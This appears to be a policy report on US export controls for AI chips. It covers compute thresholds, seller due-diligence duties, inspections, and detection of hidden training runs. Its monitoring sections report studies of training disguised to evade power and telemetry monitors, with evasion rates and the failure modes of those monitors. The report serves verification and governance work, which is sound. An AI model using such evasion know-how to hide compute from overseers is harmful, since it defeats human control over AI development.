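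Officials don't have time to question every figure, so it makes sense to start with the assumption that changes the total most. In this statement that is the training schedule, because finishing in 60 days instead of 120 adds 2,680 chips. The chat service's peak factor comes next, because the low and high published values give totals 2,290 chips apart. A signed contract with a launch date would support the short schedule, and a week of hourly traffic records would support the peak factor. Such records are better evidence than a new explanation because the customer made them for its own purposes.

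The official may have to question the applicant in writing. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* cites reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. BIS can also send someone to check a buyer before deciding on an application, but Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports only 54 such checks in fiscal 2025. At the 2023 volume of nearly 38,000 applications, that is about one check per 700 applications. Applicants should therefore send the logs and contracts with the first submission.

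### What a seller has to learn about a data center's customers

The remote access rule leaves much of the checking to the chip seller. The seller needs a license under the 12 million limit only if it has "knowledge" that the data center exceeds the limit, so without a further provision, the seller could avoid that knowledge by not asking.

Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1) addresses this through the seller's duty to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. Under the note, as quoted in National Law Review, a data center's refusal or inability to supply enough information "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the seller resolves the doubt before proceeding. The presumption therefore applies whether the data center is hiding something or just has poor records.

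Suppose a German server maker wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a Norwegian data center, which says its contracts forbid it to name its customers. Norway as a destination doesn't trigger a license requirement, but after that reply BIS will presume that the seller knows of a restricted use, even if there is none. The seller can apply for a license, give up the sale or get better information. If the site and any linked sites would hold fewer than 758 H100s in total, an inventory should be enough to show that they can't reach the 12 million limit. With 1,000 chips, the seller needs to know who owns the customers and how much capacity each one has. It is unclear whether a list without names would meet the standard of "sufficient information". Under BIS's reading of the older rule, a small site also has to show that no restricted-country company uses more than half of its compute.

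The customer checks must cover both direct and indirect ownership and control. BIS says it requires this to keep companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. The data center's records may therefore include companies that do not count toward the 12 million under the narrower reading of the license test.

Suppliers also have to ask about things a sales department does not normally know. Legal 500 points out that customers may share machines, work may move between connected sites, and an intermediary may hide who ends up with the computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) extends the warning to companies that finance foreign data centers.

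The duty is weaker further down the sales chain. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a distributor's customers do with the chips unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. BIS's guidance forbids them from avoiding that knowledge, which it calls "self-blinding", but many small resellers stand between them and the final user.

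The presumption discourages silence, but it does little about a false answer that looks complete. It also covers who the customers are, but not whether they need the compute. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing each customer's declared use with its line of business, for example through corporate records. They rate this check's effectiveness as low, which seems right. It would catch a furniture shop that wants 3,000 chips to train a language model, but not a software company that wants twice the compute it needs.

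According to National Law Review, BIS can tell a company directly that particular items pose an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs a license. BIS can do this without waiting for a seller's answers.

### Usage reports and site visits

Under the Data Center VEU program, operators had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year on their chips and how customers used them. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. Now that the program has ended, BIS can make such reports a condition of a license, but no general rule requires them. The monthly reports on American-owned data centers in the five higher-risk countries cover shipments but not how the chips are used.

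A useful report would list the chips allocated to each customer and the hours they ran. The Thai operator's training customer, for example, should occupy about 3,250 chips for 90 days and then release them. If it still has them in the fifth month, either the run took longer than planned or the customer has started work that was not in the statement. Either can be innocent, but the operator should be able to say which happened.

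A site visit checks the inventory. Inspectors compare serial numbers with the export records, usually for a random sample of the chips. If a share f of the chips is missing and the inspector checks n of them, then

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 30 at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If 1 percent are missing, that chance is 26 percent, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent. A short visit is therefore much more likely to detect a large diversion than a small one.

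Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, alleging that the scheme included deceiving inspectors about the equipment on site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines work and confirm the identity of anyone who shows them around.

Cheaper checks have also been proposed. In a live video inspection, staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go. In a random return request, BIS would name a chip by serial number and give its owner a day or two to send it to a US embassy. This would not burden owners much, because they already have to replace some chips. A study of 1,056 GPUs at an Illinois computing center found that about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. But BIS would need a central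 register of chips, which does not exist, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

### How many inspections BIS can carry out

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq. The checks covered all controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and no public figure shows how many concerned AI chips. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of them. BIS had 25 such officers when it wrote its latest budget request, or about 65 checks per officer per year. An officer with that workload can count servers but is unlikely to have time to examine a customer's training logs.

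Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that the administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS, up from the $235 million enacted for fiscal 2026. According to Mondaq, the money would pay for 290 more special agents, more than 65 officers abroad, 57 analysts, and 38 engineers to serve as expert witnesses. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The budget request also includes technical experts for licensing reviews, who could redo a compute estimate, but it includes no commitment to shorten the queue.

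Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full amount would be enough and would have BIS-accredited private auditors do much of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet. Employees could also provide information that no instrument measures, such as whether a manager picked the number of chips before anyone estimated the need. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their information brings in, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed the House's approval.

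### What an operator can see without reading customers' data

An operator's billing records show how many chips each customer has and for how long. The operator can use them to calculate the most operations a customer could have performed, without knowing what programs it ran. A customer with 500 H100s for 30 days could have done at most 1.3 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers, so it cannot have used 10^25 operations to train a model there.

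A customer's pattern of chip use can help show whether its stated purpose is true. A large training run uses many chips on one fast network for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange results. A chat service exchanges messages with outside users, and its load rises and falls with the time of day. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that a customer renting a large cluster with fast connections is much more likely than others to intend large-scale training. It also suggests that cloud companies ask customers to declare their workloads and compare the declarations with the use they observe. This works less well if one company controls several accounts, a possibility that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) tells verifiers to assume.

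Nvidia chips also report power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. The "GPU utilization" reading measures the share of time the chip is running any work, not the share of its peak performance it reaches, so an official should not use it in the training formula.

### Telling training from inference

Chips run the backward pass and update the weights only in training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update is the most recognizable part. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip's power draw drops briefly.

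Researchers put a sensor around the power cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not among those examples.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses only nine of the readings chips already report, taken once per second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, it separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, catching 98.9 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the others.

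Both teams also tested deliberately disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught three of four disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule aimed at the weight update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so hiding a run takes more chips or more time.

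A newer approach suits a compute statement better because it starts from what the operator has declared. Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current of an H200 during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. The method depends on good recordings, however. When they left out the idle state, the monitor raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, which made the mistake obvious, but other faults made it miss hidden training without any warning. An inspector can catch some of these by running known training on the chip and checking whether the monitor flags it.

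A sensor on every chip would be hard to install in a large data center. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one power meter for the whole building could detect training instead. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The test data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

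| Experiment | Signal | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip | 98.2 percent accuracy | 43 to 87 percent on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one H200 | 97 percent accuracy | 48 to 88 percent on the hardest case, at least 98 with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current of one H200, compared with permitted work | At least 99.9 percent of windows flagged | At least 99.9 percent of windows flagged |
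| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole building | At least 96 percent of runs detected | At least 87 percent of runs detected over a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the experiments used different signals and disguises. Kimpson's result comes from one chip running a small model of 168 million parameters. An operator who knew the monitor well might avoid it more successfully.

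Who controls the measurement also matters. A cloud company checking a customer can trust the chip readings because it runs the machines. But its own software collects those readings, so an official who suspects the company itself would need a meter that the company can't alter.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to separate. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers. The distinction also doesn't answer all of an official's questions, since the 12 million limit counts both kinds of work, and a chatbot and an exempt recommender system both run inference.

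### Verifying where the chips are

A chip can help prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that its maker built in. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and the message has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × response time in milliseconds

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away, so it could be in Johor but not in China. A 30-millisecond reply is weak evidence of location, because the chip may be far away or the network may be slow.

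Avellar and Grunewald report estimates that the chip software for location verification would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first. The method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and a capable opponent might deceive it, so it works best as a first check that can lead to an inspection. It also does not address rented compute, because it shows where a chip is but not who is using it.

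The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill that would require tracking, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the working H100 version supports his account.

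That bill, the Chip Security Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 and is now close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to include it in the annual defense bill. Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the President has to sign it.

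The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require chips to report their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's March text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose among several, including periodic on-site audits. If the bill becomes law this month with that deadline, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, and that a site with advance notice can prepare. That is a fair reading of the word, but the quoted text does not rule out random visits. The bill would also make chip makers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

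### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and false alarms

Customers may not want a foreign government to watch what they compute. Advocates of monitoring reply that power and temperature readings contain no text, code or weights. This holds for Rahman and Tajdari's readings, taken once a second, but less clearly for faster sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from activity inside a model. A slow meter on the building reveals much less than a fast one on each chip, which is a good reason to prefer it where it works.

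Trade secrets are a harder problem for the customer checks, because the supplier that receives a data center's customer list may also sell to those customers or compete with the data center. An independent auditor could read the list and tell the supplier only the result, but BIS has not said it would accept this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a technical alternative, in which customers use the secure hardware in their chips to prove particular facts about a job without revealing its code or data. This is still a research proposal for most of the facts an official would want.

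The costs fall unevenly, because a large cloud company already has compliance staff, while a small operator may have to hire a lawyer to find out who owns its customers. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, is concerned that BIS is adding to companies' compliance burden by stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. The effect of the measurements on running time depends on the method. Rahman and Tajdari's readings do not slow the chips measurably, but they say that another monitoring method, based on a debugging tool, adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

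False alarms may be the most serious practical objection, because even an accurate detector produces many of them when violations are rare. Suppose customers declare 1,000 jobs as inference, but 10 are really training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would catch all or nearly all of the 10 but also flag about 30 inference jobs, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, monitoring 8,000 chips would produce about 22,000 false alarms a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

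Operators can reduce the number of false alarms by watching for longer, or by acting only when many chips raise an alarm together, since a large training run uses many chips in sync. Kimpson and colleagues allowed false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations, which would be about three a day for one building. They cut the rate to 0.1 percent per run by combining a full day's observations, and still caught most of the disguised training. Any remaining alarm is a reason to ask the customer for its job records before anyone considers a penalty.

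## Choosing where to set a threshold

Regulators have to choose a threshold before they see any license applications. If it is too low, officials spend their time on harmless shipments and American sellers lose customers to foreign competitors. If it is too high, the buyers who worry the government can get what they need without applying for a license. US officials first tried to solve this problem systematically in the 1990s, for whole computers.

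### The floor and the ceiling of the 1990s

US export rules in the 1990s rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. In 1995, while the Clinton administration was planning to relax the limits, the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. Stanford University published it as *Building on the Basics*.

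The researchers looked for a floor and a ceiling for the threshold. The floor was the speed of the best computer a foreign buyer could get whatever the US government did. Such computers included foreign-made machines and American ones so small, cheap and numerous, or so easy to upgrade, that nobody could keep track of them. The ceiling was the speed of the slowest computer that could do an important military job. A threshold below the floor only costs American companies sales, and one above the ceiling lets foreign buyers get a computer that can do the job, so the threshold should lie between them. Once advances in technology raise the floor above the ceiling, no threshold can keep foreign buyers from getting a computer that can do that job.

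Goodman and his colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. Many of the military applications they collected ran at around 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. From January 1996, sellers needed a license to export computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia, and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there.

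The General Accounting Office (GAO's name at the time) reviewed the decision for Congress in 1998 and found little evidence to support the floor. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the foreign market for fast computers and had to follow US export rules, so the machines were available abroad largely because the US government allowed it. GAO also objected that the government had not studied how countries such as China would use the computers, so the ceiling was based on how American laboratories used theirs.

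That second objection is hard to answer even with better research. A slower computer can often run the same simulation given more time, and the United States had designed most of its nuclear weapons on machines far slower than 7,000 MTOPS. The ceiling is the speed below which a job becomes inconvenient, and a determined military may accept long waits.

The limit for computer exports to countries like China kept rising, reaching 190,000 MTOPS by January 2002, 27 times the civilian limit six years earlier. GAO had concluded in 2000 that MTOPS was an outdated measure because buyers could link many small computers into a fast one.

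### 4,800 and the chips that Nvidia designed around it

The first AI chip threshold was based on one product, Nvidia's A100. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100, then its main AI chip, and the forthcoming H100 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the speed of its links to other chips.

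The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into numerical thresholds that October. A chip needed a license if it reached 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could also exchange 600 billion bytes per second with other chips. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 billion bytes per second. In the preamble, BIS described at length the uses it feared, including nuclear weapons design, missile simulation and mass surveillance, but it did not calculate how much computing any of them needed. It asked for comments on whether a broader or different scope would be better.

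A chip had to reach both limits before the control applied, so Nvidia only had to get under one. It cut the link speed of the A100 to 400 billion bytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800, then did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Neither change reduced arithmetic performance. BIS later judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in a think-tank report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025).

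In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added density limits that apply to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600. CNAS (2023), a Washington research organization, credited the government with a better understanding of how companies legally get around controls, but noted that cloud access remained unresolved.

The density test was aimed at bulk orders of small chips. Its limit of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimeters, almost the size of the H100's. The limit therefore holds small chips to roughly the standard that the TPP limit sets for the largest ones. The minimum TPP of 1,600 keeps phone and laptop processors off the list, since they can be dense but are slow.

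Nvidia's next chips for China show how closely a designer can follow a published number.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.3 | TPP of 1,600 |
| RTX 4090 D | about 4,700 | Not relevant for a gaming card | TPP of 4,800 |

Each chip is below a limit by no more than a few percent. The 2022 rule did not cover the original RTX 4090 because it has no fast links to other chips. In 2023 BIS dropped the link test, and the card's TPP of about 5,300 put it on the list. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D because of this change.

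When a threshold is based on a particular product, officials know exactly what they are stopping, and nobody has to prove how much compute a weapon requires. But the threshold doesn't show how much weaker a chip must be to stop being dangerous, and companies that make slightly weaker chips will soon raise that question.

### 10^26 operations for a model

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the whole world, so BIS had to consider the quantity of chips. BIS had already decided that even small numbers of advanced chips were a significant risk in China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Elsewhere, it was concerned about clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, and about the finished models themselves.

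For models, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) comes close to the method of the 1990s. For the floor, BIS reasoned that controls below 10^26 training operations would be ineffective, because companies already stored such models around the world and foreign developers offered them too. For the ceiling, BIS reported that government experts agreed the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security, but it cited no test results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the same number, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

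BIS designed the control so that the compute threshold could rise as open models improved. The control did not apply to models with published weights or to any closed model less capable than the best published one. The reasoning is that nobody has a motive to steal a model worse than one they can download. If a company released the weights of a model as capable as a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the effective threshold for closed models would rise to about that level. The exemption required the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to decide how capable the best open model was, so it replaced a simple count of operations with a judgment about test scores. A developer could also classify its own model.

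The rule let a company train a published model with up to 2 × 10^25 additional operations, or 25 percent of the original total if that was more, without making the result subject to export controls.

### The chip allowances of the AI Diffusion Rule

Outside the allied and the embargoed countries, a buyer could receive chips totaling 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license. BIS described this as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models, but gave no calculation. The allowance equals about 1,700 H100s. Running them for a year at 40 percent utilization gives 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 model threshold, which supports the description. But the allowance renewed every January, so a buyer that took the maximum each year would have about 5,100 H100s by the third year. At the same utilization, those chips could reach the threshold in around 19 months.

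Larger orders needed a license, and BIS presumed approval until a country's total for 2025 through 2027 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Every country in the group had the same allocation, so Malta could receive as much as India. A government that gave satisfactory security assurances could get up to double the allocation, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting toward the total.

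BIS wrote that the allocation would let these countries develop any model short of the frontier, but in principle it allowed somewhat more. One company holding a country's entire allocation could reach 10^26 operations in about two months at 40 percent utilization. BIS probably expected many buyers to share the allocation, but the rule limited the country's total and distributed it first come, first served.

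Companies with a national authorization had their own, much larger caps, which BIS explained better than any other numbers in the chip rules. It estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the biggest models and how fast those clusters would grow, then set each cap about 12 months, or one generation, behind those clusters. Every figure in its table is an exact multiple of 15,825, almost exactly the TPP of an H100.

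| Quarter | Cap per company in each country (million TPP) | Divided by 15,825 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

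The rule-writers evidently chose round numbers of H100s and then converted them. If each cap was a year behind, BIS must have expected the largest training clusters to hold the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. The yearly allowance of 26.9 million also converts to a round number, 1,700 H100s.

These caps allowed a cluster to do much more than 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to do 10^26 operations. The caps alone could not prevent authorized companies from training models with that much compute outside the allied countries, so BIS also had to forbid it.

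BIS said in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it had published three years of figures to give industry predictability, and none for later years because security needs and the AI industry were changing too fast. Four months after publishing the figures, BIS announced that it would not enforce them.

### Numbers that let a product through

The next change began on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 and similar chips to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 billion bytes per second of memory bandwidth followed in January 2026.

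The Bureau of Industry and Security did not explain how it chose either number. It summarized the policy as covering the H200 "and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips". Both limits are about a third higher than the H200's figures. AMD's MI325X is much closer to them, with a TPP 0.4 percent below the limit and a bandwidth 8 percent below, so the bureau probably based the TPP limit on the AMD chip.

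In 2022 BIS set a threshold just below a product's performance to block its export, and in 2026 it set one just above that of two products so that applications to export them could avoid a presumption of denial. Neither number is evidence of how much computing power is dangerous. The memory bandwidth figure shows how much a threshold can change with the purpose of the rule. In the 2025 Diffusion Rule, BIS told sellers of some weaker chips that reviewers would check whether a chip exceeded 2,800 TPP or 1,000 billion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. That check helped officials decide which notified sales needed a closer look, while the 2026 limit determines which applications avoid the presumption of denial.

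BIS explained that the conditions attached to the policy are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The volume cap, which is half of each product's US shipments, serves that aim only loosely because it applies to each product separately and doesn't count the chips China makes itself or rents abroad.

### Whether 12 million is too low or too high

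The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing limits on shipping chips. The announcement does not show how BIS calculated the 12 million TPP threshold. Unlike the 2025 figures, it is not a round number of H100s. It equals 2,500 chips at the old threshold of 4,800 TPP, which may be a coincidence. The rule also requires existing operators to get a license if they provide "significant" computing power. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not define the word there, though it seems to have meant the same 12 million TPP.

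WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", less than half of what companies could have exported without a license under the Diffusion Rule. The comparison is imperfect because that allowance was for buyers outside the embargoed countries, and companies headquartered in China could not use it. The complaint is better supported by how little training the capacity allows. At 40 percent utilization, a customer with 12 million TPP would need about 260 years to match the largest training runs of mid-2026, if those followed Epoch AI's growth trend. Commentators who want strict controls also use a higher cutoff. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips in estimating the compute that China can use for frontier training.

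A threshold of 2,000 H100s, or about 32 million TPP, would spare many operators the paperwork and still cover nearly all the capacity that matters for training. According to ChinaTalk, three data centers in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Even a threshold 20 times higher would have covered all three. At current levels of concentration, the exact number makes little difference to whether the largest sites are covered.

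Under a limit of 32 million, a Chinese company could spread its work across several unconnected data centers, renting 2,000 H100s in each. It couldn't easily train one large model that way, since sites that pool their machines count as linked, but it could easily divide up experiments and the work of serving customers. It could do the same under a limit of 12 million, with 757 H100s per site. Ten such sites would have over four times as many chips as DeepSeek used on average to run its worldwide service in early 2025.

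The 12 million limit is arguably too high. BIS has said that small quantities of these chips in the wrong hands are a significant risk. A company from Shenzhen needs a license to buy a single H100 but can rent 757 without one, provided it is not the data center's main user. ChinaTalk welcomes the low limit partly because it also covers large inference services. A company that has copied or stolen a model still needs chips to run it.

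Which side is right depends on the rule's purpose. If BIS wants to keep Chinese developers from training models near the frontier, the threshold could be several times higher with little loss. If it wants renting to be as hard as buying, which is closer to how it described the rule, any threshold above zero is a concession to operators, who would otherwise need a license for every small customer. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more applications a year, so the concession may not need to be large. Morrison Foerster advises clients that the threshold and how compute is added up toward it are key subjects for comments. Those comments will be much more useful to BIS if they state which purpose they assume.

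In ChinaTalk's model, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of the part it can use for frontier training, some 1.2 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops delays China in reaching a given level of frontier compute by a little more than a month. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and the largest unknown is how well Commerce enforces the rule. Approval decisions, smuggling and the exemption for recommender systems could each change the result more than setting the threshold at 12 million instead of 32 million would.

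### Training thresholds in the EU, California and New York

Laws on AI safety also count operations, but they put the burden on the developer.

| Law | Threshold | What else counts | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The European Commission can designate a model below the line, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk | The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, which the EU's Parliament and Council can block |
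| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties | The legislature has to amend the law, with yearly recommendations from a state agency |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The same revenue line, after amendments in 2026 | The legislature has to amend the law |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe and to report serious incidents. For a company that crosses the threshold, this means some staff work and public scrutiny. Under the Diffusion Rule, sending a model over the same 10^26 threshold to a customer in most countries would have required a license, which BIS would have refused by default. Setting a threshold too low does little harm if the result is a few unnecessary reports, but more if the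 result is a ban.

The European threshold is ten times lower, but crossing it creates only a presumption, which the developer can contest. The Commission also treats a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties. The American states consider a company's revenue as well as the operation count, so that a university or small startup with a large model avoids the heavier duties. Revenue is much easier to check than operations, but it is less informative about the model.

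### How fast a fixed number ages

The largest training runs soon exceeded these thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released six months after BIS published its 10^26 threshold, took five times that many operations to train. If the largest runs of mid-2026 took 2.5 × 10^27 operations, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, a model exactly at the California and New York threshold uses 4 percent of the compute of a frontier model, and one at the EU threshold uses 0.4 percent.

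The number of affected models grows accordingly. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts model counts for the end of 2028, with 90 percent ranges.

| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 |
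| 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 |

Both forecasts depend on developers continuing to scale up training as they did before 2025. Some have since shifted effort to reinforcement learning, where compute is harder for outsiders to count, so the true number may be higher or lower than forecast.

Chip thresholds also become outdated. The 4,800 threshold was just below the performance of Nvidia's best AI chip when the government chose it. The H100 now has more than three times that performance, and the B200 about seven and a half times. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the total 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold so far is 2.6 times what it was a year earlier. If that rate holds, a capacity threshold of 12 million TPP will need to rise to the following amounts to stay the same share of the world's stock.

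| November | TPP with the same share as 12 million in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 31 million |
| 2028 | 81 million |
| 2029 | 211 million |

If BIS leaves a threshold fixed, it falls further behind the computing American companies have, and a rule-writer who wants to slow down a rival may prefer that. But ordinary customers will use more computing every year for the same kinds of business, and they will cross the threshold without doing anything new. In the 1990s the government chose to keep up, raising the civilian limit 27-fold in six years. It had little alternative, because by then office computers were approaching the old limits.

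Better software has the opposite effect, since it lets the same chips do more useful work each year. A threshold that looks stricter every year relative to the largest clusters may be getting looser in terms of what a customer can accomplish under it.

### Absolute or relative thresholds

A relative threshold adjusts automatically as the frontier advances. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth. Regulators could plan their staffing around such a steady number.

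Companies at the frontier keep their compute totals secret, so a developer can count its own operations but can't tell whether it is within a factor of ten of a competitor's unpublished run. Someone would have to collect the figures and announce the threshold, which would reveal roughly how large the biggest run had been. A developer's duties might also change in the middle of training because of something another company had done.

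The Diffusion Rule's company caps were a compromise. BIS forecast the frontier once, set the caps a year behind it and published them as fixed numbers for three years. Companies could plan, and the caps would rise without further action, but an error in the forecast would last until the next annual review. If BIS decided that the 12 million limit should grow, a simpler version would suit it. The rule could state a schedule, such as the table above, and BIS could depart from it when it had a reason.

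The cap on shipments to China at half of US shipments is relative in another way. The applicant already has the US shipment figure, so the cap avoids the secrecy problem, but an operator in Johor has no such figure.

### Who can change the number

Congress distrusted the computer export limits of the 1990s and slowed increases to them. From late 1997, the President had to report to Congress and wait 180 days before a higher limit took effect, a wait Congress later cut to 60 days. The speed of ordinary computers was doubling in well under two years, so a limit delayed by 180 days was already partly out of date when it took effect.

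BIS can now change its thresholds by publishing new ones, and it can act even faster by sending a letter to an individual company, as it did with the A100 and the H20. That speed let BIS respond to redesigned chips, but it also led to a worldwide framework that the next administration abandoned within months, leaving operators to follow rules that nobody was enforcing. Holland & Knight lists the low-volume allowance among the parts of the framework that disappeared in November.

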